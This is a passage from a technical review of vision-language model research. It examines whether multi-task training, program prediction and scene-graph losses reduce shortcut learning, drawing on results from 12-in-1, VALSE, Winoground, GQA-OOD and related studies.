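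A model may need to process the same words differently for different tasks. With a phrase, for instance, it only has to find the matching image region, while with a question it must find the right objects and then reason further. Lu and colleagues therefore start the text with a task token, which identifies the dataset.

In each training iteration, the model trains on one batch from every dataset in turn, updating its parameters after each batch. If every dataset got equal turns for 40,000 iterations, with the batch sizes Lu and colleagues used, the model would see the Visual Genome questions about 4 times and RefCOCOg about 156 times, so it could overfit to RefCOCOg. A model trained on RefCOCOg alone needs only about 5,000 iterations.

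Their solution is a schedule called dynamic stop-and-go:

1. Every dataset starts in "go" mode and supplies a batch in every iteration.
2. After each full pass through a dataset, the procedure checks the model's performance on that dataset's validation examples.
3. If performance has improved by less than 0.1 per cent over two passes, the dataset switches to "stop" mode and supplies a batch only every fourth iteration.
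4. If performance then falls 0.5 per cent below its best level, the dataset returns to "go" mode.

Dropping a finished dataset altogether would let the model forget it, because the other datasets keep changing the trunk. The small datasets soon entered "stop" mode, returned to "go" mode a few times, and were then used only for occasional updates.

Task tokens and stop-and-go training matter about as much as the joint training itself. Taking turns between tasks without either raised the average score from 67.03 to 67.92. Adding both raised it to 69.08, and removing either one lowered it to about 68.5. Training first on the quickest or the slowest group of tasks didn't help. Akula and colleagues used a simpler schedule that alternated between tasks at a set ratio, so their result may understate how much GQA-Rel can help.

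### How much the extra tasks added

Lu and colleagues also trained one model for each of the four groups. This makes it possible to separate the benefit of more data for similar tasks from the benefit of different tasks. The figures below are average scores for each group:

| Test data | Separate models | One model per group | One model for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (3 datasets) | 54.81 | 55.94 | 56.35 |
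| Retrieval (2) | 63.13 | 65.53 | 63.61 |
| Picking out regions (5) | 72.58 | 74.93 | 75.52 |
| Verification (2) | 75.39 | 75.57 | 77.61 |
| All twelve | 67.03 | 68.72 | 69.08 |
| RefCOCOg alone | 72.21 | 75.30 | 75.96 |

(The RefCOCOg scores are lower than those in Akula and colleagues' experiment because these models chose among automatically detected boxes instead of annotated ones.)

The joint model beat the separate models on eleven of the twelve datasets, by 0.25 to 4.19 points, and scored 1.1 points lower on the other, COCO retrieval. But 1.69 of the 2.05 points gained on average came from training on datasets of the same kind. For RefCOCOg, other region-picking datasets accounted for 3.09 of the 3.75 points. Such datasets give the model more practice at the same task, but they may also contain the same shortcuts, so this part of the gain is little evidence that a different task can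 discourage shortcuts.

Merging the four groups added only 0.36 points to the average, and nearly all of that came from NLVR2, which improved by 3.8 points. The other eleven datasets gained less than 0.1 points on average. Lu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so differences that small could be due to chance.

Joint training did limit overfitting in some cases. The validation score on SNLI-VE soon began to fall when a model trained on that task alone, but it kept improving in joint training. A shared trunk might provide this kind of general regularisation, although this evidence also comes from ordinary data.

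### Conflicts between tasks

To find out which tasks help each other, Lu and colleagues chose one dataset from each group and trained a model on every pair. Each figure below is the percentage change in a task's score, relative to training on that task alone:

| Task tested | Added VQA | Added Flickr30k retrieval | Added Visual7W | Added NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | – | +0.38 | +0.38 | −0.20 |
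| Flickr30k retrieval | +0.46 | – | +0.23 | −4.13 |
| Visual7W | +0.39 | +0.78 | – | +0.24 |
| NLVR2 | +2.29 | +1.47 | +0.67 | – |

Training on NLVR2 and retrieval together lowered retrieval performance by 4.13 per cent, or about 2.5 points, but improved NLVR2 performance by 1.47 per cent. Researchers can therefore miss a conflict between tasks if they check only the task that benefits.

The effects of larger mixtures can't be predicted from the results for pairs. Retrieval fell by 4.36 per cent when Visual7W and NLVR2 were both added, but rose by 0.49 per cent with VQA and NLVR2, apparently because VQA offset the harm. In the full model, leaving out both verification datasets raised the average on the other ten datasets only slightly, from 67.38 to 67.56.

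### Does the model link words to objects more consistently?

If joint training gives a model one shared way of linking words to objects, a model that can answer "What color is the largest dog?" should also be able to find the "largest dog" in the image. Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,500 images that had both VQA questions and phrases from RefCOCO or RefCOCO+. They paired every question with every phrase about the same image, which gave 111,275 pairs, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both parts right.

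Pairs with more words in common received more weight. Let $d$ be the number of nouns and adjectives that a question and phrase share. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and $b$ be 1 if the box is right, and let both be 0 otherwise. The consistency score is

$$C=\frac{\sum d\,a\,b}{\sum d},$$

where the sums run over all pairs. A pair with no words in common has no effect.

The separate models scored 55.40 per cent and the joint model 58.30. After further fine-tuning on each task, the score was 64.64 per cent.

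The first increase, 2.9 points in the consistency score, is about what better accuracy on each task would produce. If success on a question and success on a phrase were independent, the chance of getting both right would be the product of the two accuracies. On the full test sets, joint training raised VQA accuracy from 71.2 to 72.6 per cent, and average accuracy on RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ from 73.8 to 76.9 per cent. The product rises from 52.6 to 55.8 per cent, a gain of 3.2 points. The test therefore gives little evidence that joint training linked the two skills more closely.

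The second increase is harder to explain. Fine-tuning raised the product of the accuracies by at most one point but the consistency score by 6.3 points. The fine-tuned models also no longer share a trunk, since each task has its own copy. One possible explanation is that the VQA model had already been trained on the test images. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned one set of models on data without those images and another on the full data, but they don't say which set they used in this test. The full VQA data include the RefCOCO test images, and perhaps the same questions.

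### Test images in another task's training data

Many vision-language datasets use the same photographs, so one task's test images may appear in another task's training data. For example, a training phrase that mentions a "blue striped ball" could help the model answer "What color is the striped ball?" about the same image in a VQA test. An improvement from multi-task training might come from this leaked information instead of better reasoning.

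Lu and colleagues found that all the RefCOCOg test images also occur in the training or validation data of VQA and of COCO retrieval. The share of these test images is 63 per cent for GuessWhat's data, 53 for RefCOCO's, 41 for Visual Genome's and 31 for GQA's.

To prevent leakage, Lu and colleagues collected the test images of all twelve datasets and removed them from every training and validation set, leaving the test sets unchanged. The datasets lost 13 per cent of their images on average. RefCOCOg lost more than most, going from 80,512 training phrases to 65,514. With less data, the average score of the separate models fell slightly, from 67.25 to 67.03. They never trained the joint model on the uncleaned data, so their results don't show how much leakage would have inflated its scores.

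Akula and colleagues do not describe any such cleaning in their GQA-Rel experiment. If 31 per cent of the Ref-Adv images were also in GQA, they would account for about 1,150 of the 3,704 phrases. With joint training, the model got 112 more phrases right. If leakage explained the whole gain, accuracy would have risen by nearly ten points on those 1,150 phrases and not at all on the rest. That would be a large effect, but not impossible.

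Their control experiments make it less likely that the improvement comes from seeing the test images in another task alone. VQA includes all the RefCOCOg test images, but joint training with VQA left accuracy on Ref-Adv unchanged and lowered it on the ordinary test set from 83.63 to 82.10 per cent. Training on GQA-Rel before RefCOCOg involved the same image overlap as training on both together, and it brought no gain either.

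But the overlap with GQA could matter more than the overlap with VQA, because GQA's relational questions describe how the objects in an image are arranged, which is what Ref-Adv phrases test. Training on VQA first also raised the Ref-Adv score by two points, and leakage might have contributed to that. Scoring the Ref-Adv phrases separately for images that are in GQA and images that aren't would help check for leakage without any new training.

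### Captions with one detail changed

*VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a model detects a small error in a caption. Each item has an image, a correct caption and a "foil", which is the same caption with one detail changed. In the existence test, "There are no animals shown" becomes "There are animals shown". In the test of swapped participants, a man shouting at a woman becomes a woman shouting at a man. The benchmark includes only items for which at least two of three people chose the caption over the foil.

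Parcalabescu and colleagues compared 12-in-1 with a ViLBERT that had been pretrained on web captions and trained no further. Neither model was trained on the benchmark. Both can score how well a text matches an image, and the benchmark computes two measures from these scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of items in which the caption scores higher than its own foil. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct caption scores higher than a randomly chosen foil, even if they belong to different images. Guessing gives 50 on both measures.

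The last column gives the pairwise accuracy of the better of two language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2, which pick the more probable sentence without access to the image.

| What changes | ViLBERT, pairwise | 12-in-1, pairwise | ViLBERT, AUROC | 12-in-1, AUROC | Text only, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 65.5 | 95.6 | 52.5 | 96.3 | 61.8 |
| Singular or plural | 61.2 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
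| Number, balanced | 58.6 | 76.7 | 50.8 | 72.0 | 51.6 |
| Number, small only | 62.9 | 80.2 | 51.6 | 77.8 | 49.8 |
| Number, foils smaller | 73.7 | 77.3 | 53.5 | 75.1 | 69.5 |
| Spatial relation | 57.2 | 67.7 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
| Action | 70.7 | 65.9 | 57.2 | 61.3 | 66.8 |
| Participants swapped | 68.3 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 76.9 |
| Answer about a pronoun | 47.2 | 75.7 | 49.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 |
| The same, separate images | 48.1 | 69.2 | 49.9 | 59.6 | 50.0 |
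| Noun | 86.9 | 86.9 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Average | 63.7 | 75.1 | 54.9 | 69.2 | 60.7 |

12-in-1 does much better on average by both measures, and it nearly solves the existence test. But it does worse on the swapped participants, which are the closest match to the word-order shortcut because the caption and the foil contain the same words. On these 949 items, its pairwise accuracy is 9.4 points lower than ViLBERT's, a difference of more than four standard errors, and its AUROC is 55.0 compared with ViLBERT's 57.8.

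The text-only results make this fall harder to interpret. Swapping the participants often produces an odd sentence, such as "A ball throws a tennis player", and a language model can pick the right caption 76.9 per cent of the time without the image. ViLBERT may have done better than 12-in-1 partly by favouring plausible sentences. If so, training on twelve datasets may have weakened that bias rather than an understanding of who does what. Still, 12-in-1 has little of that understanding, since it gets only 58.9 per cent right.

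The spatial relations have the same problem. 12-in-1 gains 10.5 points on them but remains almost ten points below the text-only model, and its AUROC is only 55.8. Most of the other tests have little bias of this kind, so gains on them are more likely to reflect use of the image.

### Better reasoning or more familiar data?

Even where 12-in-1 clearly does better, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the ViLBERT model it is compared with wasn't trained on any of the twelve datasets. A fairer test would fine-tune ViLBERT on one of them, such as COCO retrieval, and measure how much of 12-in-1's advantage remained.

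12-in-1 had also trained on data much like the benchmark's. Parcalabescu and colleagues took the existence and counting items from Visual7W questions, the plural and spatial-relation items from COCO captions, and the pronoun items from dialogues about COCO images. 12-in-1's training included COCO captions, Visual7W and several other datasets built on COCO images. Only the two action tests use images from a source outside its training data, and they are the only tests on which its pairwise accuracy fell.

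An experiment without any extra tasks supports this explanation. In *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) pretrained two close copies of ViLBERT, one on web captions and the other on COCO captions. They tested both on FOIL, the dataset that supplied the benchmark's noun items. In this test, the model judges each text separately and has to accept the correct captions and reject the foils.

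| Model | Correct captions accepted | Foils rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT copy, web captions | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| ViLBERT copy, COCO captions | 95.0% | 49.0% |
| ViLBERT on VALSE's noun items | 98.8% | 12.9% |
| 12-in-1 on VALSE's noun items | 94.3% | 48.8% |

Changing the source of the captions had almost exactly the same effect as training on twelve datasets. The two experiments used different samples of FOIL, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that familiar captions could explain the whole improvement on nouns. They may not explain the much larger gain on existence, which Hendricks and Nematzadeh didn't test.

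Hendricks and Nematzadeh found that models of this type have more trouble with verbs than with subjects or objects. Their benchmark, SVO-Probes, pairs a sentence such as "A girl lies on the grass" with images in which only the subject, the verb or the object differs. It covers 421 verbs, and their standard replica of ViLBERT averaged 64.3 per cent. They didn't test 12-in-1, but its weak results on actions fit this pattern.

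Familiarity with its twelve datasets may also hurt 12-in-1 on other data. In *Seeing past words*, Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues (2020) tested how well ViLBERT and 12-in-1 could tell correct captions from random ones. On COCO, ViLBERT scored 97.4 per cent and 12-in-1 scored 96.4. On web captions, ViLBERT scored 96.8 per cent and 12-in-1 only 84.9, although both had been pretrained on such captions. 12-in-1 rejected more than a quarter of the correct ones. Parcalabescu and colleagues suggest that it forgot part of its pretraining while learning the twelve datasets. A stricter threshold for accepting captions can't fully explain the drop, because 12-in-1 was no better than ViLBERT at rejecting the wrong ones.

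### A shift from even to odd numbers

The same study includes a test in which the data really do shift between training and testing. Parcalabescu and colleagues turned counting questions from Visual7W into statements such as "There are four zebras", with foils that give a different number. They fine-tuned ViLBERT and 12-in-1 on these statements and compared them in three settings. The first kept the natural mix of numbers, and the second limited the most common ones. In the third, the correct number was always even in training and always odd in testing. The table gives pairwise accuracy, averaged over three runs:

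| Setting | ViLBERT | 12-in-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix of numbers | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Common numbers limited | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Even in training, odd in testing | 17.9 | 13.5 |

12-in-1 has a clear advantage in the first two settings, especially when guessing common numbers is less useful. But in the third, both models do far worse than chance, accepting at most 0.3 per cent of the correct statements. They probably learned to reject any statement with an odd number, because doing so was never a mistake in training.

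No training item had an odd number as the right answer, so this shortcut had no minority examples. As in the toy example, learning a useful skill beforehand didn't stop the model from adopting a rule that the training data never contradicted. 12-in-1's earlier training included counting questions with odd answers, but that didn't protect it either.

However, its training on the twelve datasets had ended before this fine-tuning began. The experiment therefore tests transfer from a multi-task model rather than joint training itself. If the other counting questions had stayed in the training data, the model would have continued to see examples with odd answers, and the result might have been different.

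### Other tests of word order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) would be a better test of word order than VALSE, but its results don't include 12-in-1. The benchmark has 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order. In one item, for example, the first caption describes a tree inside a shopping cart, and the second describes the cart up in the tree. Each caption matches a different image, so a model can't solve an item by choosing the more plausible sentence.

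The text score is the share of items in which the model picks the right caption for both images. The image score is the share in which it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score is the share in which it gets all of these choices right.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| ViLBERT | 23.75 | 7.25 | 4.75 |
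| UniT | 19.50 | 6.25 | 4.00 |

The ViLBERT here had again trained only on web captions. UniT is a transformer trained jointly on eight datasets, for tasks including object detection, VQA and several text-only ones. It did no better than ViLBERT, and both were below chance on every measure. So training on many tasks doesn't by itself teach a model to use word order. But UniT also differs from ViLBERT in architecture and pretraining, and it learned to match images with captions only in a final round of fine-tuning on COCO, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of joint training.

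Running 12-in-1 on Ref-Adv would be more informative. Ref-Adv uses images from the RefCOCOg test set, which the cleaned splits keep out of all twelve training sets, so leakage between tasks wouldn't affect the result. The baseline would be a ViLBERT fine-tuned on the cleaned RefCOCOg data alone. A third model, trained only on the five region-picking datasets, would show whether any gain came from different tasks or just from more phrases.

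## Does predicting the reasoning steps of a question help?

An auxiliary task can use the same images and sentences as the main task. In *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA*, Kervadec and colleagues trained a small vision-language transformer to predict the reasoning steps of each GQA question along with its answer. This raised accuracy a little on questions with rare answers and more on questions with common answers. Most of the benefit for rare answers came from predicting which image regions each step refers to, while predicting the steps themselves did almost nothing.

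### From a question to a program

GQA stores the reasoning behind each question as a short program. One question asks whether the boat to the left of a flag looks small or large. Its program has three steps:

| Step | Operation | Words it uses | Image region | Earlier step it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select | "flag" | The flag | – |
| 2 | Relate | "boat" | The boat | 1 |
| 3 | Choose size | "small", "large" | – | 2 |

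The first step finds the flag, the second moves to the boat on its left, and the third decides which of the two sizes fits the boat. The words and regions are the arguments of an operation, and the last column lists its dependencies.

Here each step depends only on the one before it. The question "Are there nuts or vegetables?" needs a program with one branch that checks for nuts, another that checks for vegetables, and an "or" operation that combines the results. The version of GQA that Kervadec and colleagues used has 212 different operations and programs of at most nine steps.

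### How the model predicts the program

The model is a compact version of LXMERT with 26 million parameters, compared with 212 million in the original. Its answer head works from a single vector that summarises the question and the image. Kervadec and colleagues attached a second head, the program decoder, to the same vector. It works in three stages:

1. A recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, starts from the summary vector and generates a vector $h_i$ for each step. A further layer turns $h_i$ into an operation. The sequence ends when this layer predicts a stop label.
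2. A small network compares $h_i$ with the vector of each word and estimates the probability that the word is an argument of step $i$. The decoder does the same for each object that the detector has found.
3. A second recurrent network starts from $h_i$ and predicts which other steps the operation depends on.

Training minimises the answer loss plus four losses for the program:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{operation}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dependency}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}}+\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{region}} .$$

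The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1, and $\delta$ is 100. The boxes that GQA's annotators drew rarely match the detector's boxes exactly, so the region label for each detected box depends on how much it overlaps with the annotated one.

The answer head never receives the predicted program, so the model could predict the right program and still answer with a guess.

### Training first on perfect vision

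Kervadec and colleagues combined program prediction with a method called oracle transfer, in which the model first learns from a perfect description of each image. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues introduced the method in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (2021) because they suspected that poor vision causes shortcuts. If the detector misses the flag or labels it as a kite, correct reasoning cannot lead the model to the boat. The best the model can do is give a common answer, which training rewards.

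Oracle transfer first trains the model on the objects that GQA's annotators listed, instead of the detector's output. After up to 40 passes through the data, the model switches to the detector's output and trains for about ten more. BERT-like pretraining, such as masked prediction, can come between the two stages. When Kervadec and colleagues added program prediction, they used the program losses in every stage, so that the model had to keep identifying the reasoning steps when its visual input became unreliable.

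The second stage is essential. After the first stage alone, the model scored 58.8 per cent on GQA's validation questions when it received the detector's labels, below an ordinary model's 61.7 per cent. Retraining the whole model on the detector's output raised its score to 66.3 per cent.

One example suggests what the model carries over. The question asks whether a fork is to the right or left of a bowl, but the detector has mislabelled the fork as a knife. The attention heads that Kervadec and colleagues examined in the ordinary model gave the fork little weight. After oracle transfer, the corresponding heads focused on it despite the wrong label.

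They also checked whether rare answers involve objects that are harder to detect. At an intersection over union of 0.5, the detector found 75.8 per cent of the objects needed for questions with rare answers and 77.1 per cent of those needed for questions with common answers, so missed objects can't explain much of the difference in accuracy. But this test only measures whether a box covers the object, and the features inside the box may still be misleading.

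### Why programs might reduce the number of examples needed

Kervadec and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for program prediction. It concerns sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given probability.

They assume that answering questions involves a set of reasoning modes, such as comparing sizes or checking whether something exists. The question $q$ determines the weight $\pi_r$ of each mode, and the mode itself is a function $g_r$ of the image $v$:

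$$y=\sum_r \pi_r(q)\,g_r(v).$$

They also assume that questions needing the same mode have similar vectors. The weight of a mode is then roughly $\gamma_r^{\top}q$, where $\gamma_r$ is the centre of that mode's cluster of questions. Finally, each $g_r$ is a sum of terms of the form $a(\beta^{\top}v)^p$.

A network trained only on answers has to learn the choice of mode and the mode itself as one function, made up of products of the form $(\gamma_r^{\top}q)\,a(\beta^{\top}v)^p$. Extending an earlier theorem about two-layer networks, Kervadec and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of examples this takes. Each product contributes to the bound in proportion to

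$$p\,|a|\,\lVert\gamma_r\rVert\,\lVert\beta\rVert^p .$$

They assume that, with program labels, the network's hidden layers learn to encode which mode a question needs. The network can then learn to choose a mode and to carry it out as separate tasks. For carrying out a mode, the earlier theorem gives the same expression without $\lVert\gamma_r\rVert$.

The saving therefore equals the length of $\gamma_r$. If its $k$ components follow a standard normal distribution, the expected length is

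$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{k+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{k}{2}\right)}\approx\sqrt{k}.$$

The formula gives about 23 for vectors with 512 components and 28 for vectors with 768, which Kervadec and colleagues describe as a factor of around 20. It gives about 11 for the compact model in their experiments, which uses vectors with 128 components.

The factor shouldn't be read as a forecast, because the theorem applies to very wide two-layer networks rather than transformers. The argument also assumes that program labels separate the two tasks, which is much of what it needs to establish. The factor depends on how the question vectors are scaled, and would be 1 if every $\gamma_r$ had length 1. The comparison also omits the examples needed to learn which mode to choose.

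Most importantly, both quantities are upper bounds. If one method needs at most 2,000 examples and another at most 100, the true numbers might be 80 and 90. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that comparing bounds isn't conclusive, but they think the real saving may be larger than their estimate because choosing a mode is probably harder than their linear formula implies.

They also tested this by training on between 5 and 100 per cent of the GQA data. With program prediction, the model needed less data to match the ordinary model's accuracy. This supports the argument that program prediction reduces the data needed, but doesn't confirm the size of the reduction the argument predicts, and they measured accuracy on ordinary validation questions. A model that needs fewer examples might also learn more from the few training questions with rare answers, but neither the theorem nor this experiment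 shows that it does.

### Did accuracy on rare answers improve?

The test for this is GQA-OOD, which separates rare ("tail") answers from common ("head") ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the relative gap as a share of tail accuracy:

| Training | Tail | Head | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without pretraining* | | | | |
| Answers only | 42.9 | 49.5 | 6.6 | 15.4% |
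| Oracle transfer | 48.2 | 54.6 | 6.4 | 13.3% |
| Oracle transfer and programs | 48.8 | 56.1 | 7.3 | 15.0% |
| *With pretraining* | | | | |
| Answers only | 47.5 | 55.2 | 7.7 | 16.2% |
| Oracle transfer | 47.1 | 54.8 | 7.7 | 16.3% |
| Oracle transfer and programs | 48.0 | 56.6 | 8.6 | 17.9% |

Without pretraining, oracle transfer raises tail accuracy by 5.3 points, and adding program prediction raises it by only another 0.6. This smaller gain still exceeds the standard deviations over three training runs, which were 0.3 for oracle transfer alone and 0.1 with program prediction added.

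With pretraining, the full method beats the model trained only on answers by 0.5 points. The full method's standard deviation over three runs was 0.6, and Kervadec and colleagues ran the comparison model only once, so the gain could easily be chance. The test set is also small (1,063 questions with rare answers), so half a point is about five questions. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between them on this set is about two points.

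Accuracy rose more on common answers than on rare ones. In the pretrained case, the full method added 1.4 points on common answers, and the gap widened from 7.7 to 8.6 points. A model that replaced guessing with reasoning should show the opposite pattern, because guessing already works fairly well when the answer is common. The results therefore don't support the idea that predicting programs makes a model less dependent on common answers. They don't show that it became more dependent on them either, because the 0.9-point change in the gap is well within the margin of error. The simplest explanation is that the model became slightly better at answering questions in general.

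A more accurate detector didn't narrow the gap between common and rare answers either. When Kervadec and colleagues switched to VinVL, the full method's accuracy rose by 3.1 points on common answers, to 59.7 per cent, but by only 1.1 points on rare ones, to 49.1 per cent. This widened the gap to 10.6 points. The full-sized LXMERT, which has eight times as many parameters and doesn't predict programs, did slightly better on rare answers (49.8 per cent) and worse on common ones (57.7 per cent).

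Pretraining also reduced the benefit of the full method. Tail accuracy was 48.8 per cent without pretraining and 48.0 per cent with it, even though pretraining took about 100 hours on two processors and the version without it took about nine hours on one.

*X-GGM* (2021) came closer to the pattern expected from a defence against shortcuts. It trains LXMERT with a graph-generation scheme that doesn't explicitly use the structure of the question. Tail accuracy rose by 2.67 points and head accuracy fell by 0.19, so the gap between them narrowed by almost three points. On a test set of this size, that result is suggestive but not conclusive.

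### Which part of the program mattered?

To find out which labels were useful, Kervadec and colleagues added the program losses one after another, without pretraining or oracle transfer. They evaluated on validation questions, 17,163 of which have rare answers, so the results are more precise than those on the test set.

| What the model predicts | Tail | All GQA validation questions |
|---|---|---|
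| Answer only | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| Answer and operations | 46.5 | 62.5 |
| The same, plus dependencies | 46.8 | 62.8 |
| The same, plus words | 47.3 | 63.7 |
| The same, plus image regions | 49.9 | 66.2 |

The first three kinds of label describe the structure of the question. Together they raised overall accuracy by 1.5 points, but accuracy on the tail, the questions with rare answers, rose by only 0.4, which is less than the standard error of about half a point. Adding the region labels, which link this structure to the image, raised overall accuracy by a further 2.5 points and tail accuracy by 2.6.

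One likely reason is that GQA's questions follow fixed patterns. A model can probably infer from the wording alone that a question of the form "Does the X to the left of the Y look small or large?" needs the operations select, relate and choose size. Learning to predict the operations therefore does little to make the trunk encode anything about the image. Predicting the regions, however, requires the model to find the X and the Y in the image.

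Another experiment supports this. Predicting programs made almost no difference when Kervadec and colleagues attached the decoder before the layers in which image and text exchange information. Tail accuracy was 49.9 per cent, compared with 50.0 for oracle transfer alone. With the decoder after those layers, it was 50.4 per cent.

They also replaced each question's program with one from another question, much as Caruana had shuffled auxiliary labels. Tail accuracy fell to 45.7 per cent, below the 46.9 per cent of the model that predicted only answers. The gain from real programs therefore comes from the information in the labels, not from a general regularising effect on the trunk.

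The ablation has some weaknesses. Each figure comes from a single training run. The region loss had a weight of 100, so the other losses might have helped more with larger weights. Kervadec and colleagues also never trained a model on the region labels without the rest of the program, which would have shown whether the operations were needed. Other researchers have trained models to link words to regions without any program.

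In the same figures, programs and oracle transfer provide much the same benefit for rare answers. Programs alone raise tail accuracy from 46.9 per cent to 49.9, oracle transfer alone raises it to 50.0, and the two together raise it to 50.4. The benefits may overlap because both methods rely on the annotators' descriptions of the objects in each image. Kervadec and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary, and the combination has a clearer advantage across all validation questions (67.4 per cent, compared with 66.2 and 66.4 for the methods alone).

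The model learned its auxiliary task well. Its scores for visual arguments had an area under the curve of about 97 per cent, which is the chance that a region a reasoning step refers to scores higher than one it doesn't. So a failure to learn the programs doesn't easily explain the small gains on rare answers.

### Programs for questions that people write

For questions written by people, somebody has to work out the steps and mark the regions, which Kervadec and colleagues describe as costly.

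GQA's fixed patterns may also limit what a model learns from it. Agrawal and colleagues found that the accuracy of ViLBERT trained on GQA fell by 47 per cent on Visual Genome questions whose answer was "dog" and by 43 per cent on those whose answer was "cat". They attribute this to the way GQA phrases questions with those answers. Moving from GQA to Visual Genome is a harsher shift than moving to rare answers within GQA, and the program experiments don't include one like it. Oracle transfer without programs did carry over somewhat to another dataset, raising accuracy on the standard VQA test from 69.7 to 70.2 per cent.

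*Visual Program Distillation* (Hu, Stretcu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write five candidate programs for each question. Software ran each program with tools such as an object detector and discarded those that gave the wrong answer. The language model then rewrote the steps of the best remaining program as ordinary text.

They used this text to train PaLI-3 and PaLI-X, vision-language models with 5 and 55 billion parameters. The loss has two equally weighted parts:

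$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} .$$

The same model produces a short answer or an explanation, depending on the instruction it receives. As in the GQA experiments, it can answer without producing the steps first. If none of the five programs gives the right answer, the question contributes only to the answer loss.

The filter checks only a program's answer, so a program with faulty reasoning can pass. If five wrong programs answered a yes/no question at random, at least one would pass about 97 per cent of the time. Still, the larger model set new records on eight VQA tasks and on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, and human raters found its explanations more consistent and faithful than those of a version trained without programs. These results show that generated steps can be useful training data at a much larger scale, but a model can score higher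 on benchmarks without relying less on shortcuts.

### Predicting a scene graph

A model can also learn to predict the image's structure instead of the question's. Herzig, Mendelson and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs*, tested this with BLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. They took about 100,000 images with scene graphs from Visual Genome, turned the graphs into captions, created false captions by changing the graphs (so that "dog chasing cat" became "cat chasing dog"), and trained the model to predict the objects and relations in each graph.

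They measured the effect with Winoground's group score, which counts an item only if the model matches both captions and both images correctly.

| Training | Group score |
|---|---|
| Original BLIP | 15.0 |
| Captions from scene graphs | 16.5 |
| The same, plus false captions | 19.0 |
| The same, plus graph prediction from the image's summary vector | 17.5 |
| The same, but prediction from separate tokens | 20.0 |
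| The same, but the tokens have their own parameters | 21.5 |

The usual multi-task design, shown in the fourth row, scored 1.5 points lower than leaving out graph prediction. The task helped only when Herzig and colleagues gave it extra tokens, which exchange information with the rest of the image through attention. The best result came when those tokens also had their own parameters, so sharing less of the trunk worked better than sharing all of it.

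The rise from 19.0 to 21.5 is ten of Winoground's 400 items, less than one standard error if the two results are treated as independent. Relations seem to have a clearer effect. When Herzig and colleagues removed them from the graphs, the full method scored 15.8, close to the original BLIP. But this also removed the relations from the captions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction task.

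Training with altered captions improved sensitivity to word order more than the full scene-graph method did. On ARO, a test of this sensitivity using Flickr30k captions, the original BLIP scored 27.9 per cent and the full scene-graph method scored 70.0. A version of BLIP trained with altered captions and no graph prediction scored 85.0. To stop a model from ignoring word order, showing it captions with the words in the wrong order may work better than adding a task that requires structure only indirectly.

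These scores are now well out of date. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports a Winoground group score of 66.0 for an openly available model. Its method also uses scene graphs, but extracts them from the captions at test time instead of training the model to predict them.

### Reasoning steps in newer models

Many current vision-language models write out their reasoning as text before they answer. Training on such steps resembles program prediction, except that the model can use the steps directly when it answers. Recent experiments are no more encouraging about adding steps for their own sake.

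*From Illusion to Intention* (2025) describes a model that can inspect parts of an image as it reasons. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped taking these visual steps but still answered 87.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers attribute this score to the model exploiting correlations in the question and image. Rewarding the steps preserves them, but doesn't by itself show that the answers depend on them.

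*The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on causal questions with and without written chains of causes. The chains made no significant difference to the quality of the causal chains the models later produced. LLaVA-NeXT scored 7.28 with them and 7.29 without on the hardest level of question, and MiniGPT-4 scored 0.54 and 0.53. MiniGPT-4 had scored 2.05 before fine-tuning, so both kinds of training made its chains worse.

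The format of the reasoning steps can affect how well a model generalises to different data. *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve mazes using several kinds of written or visual steps, then tested it on mazes of other sizes. The most successful formats recorded little more than the coordinates of the path, which still tie the reasoning to places in the image, as the region labels did in GQA.

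## Do auxiliary losses that link words to image regions work for the reason given?

In the program experiments, most of the benefit for rare answers came from predicting the image regions that each reasoning step refers to. Other researchers have trained models to link language to image regions without using programs. They reason that a model that grounds its words in the image has less need to guess from the question. Some of their auxiliary losses train the model to match words to objects, some train it to predict where objects are, and some push its answers to depend on regions that people marked as relevant.

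Each approach has raised accuracy on some test, but better grounding may not be the cause. Training with random regions worked as well as training with the right ones in the best-known check, which used a model older than the transformers discussed here. Later experiments with better controls found that correct regions did help, though much less in a transformer.

### Matching words to objects

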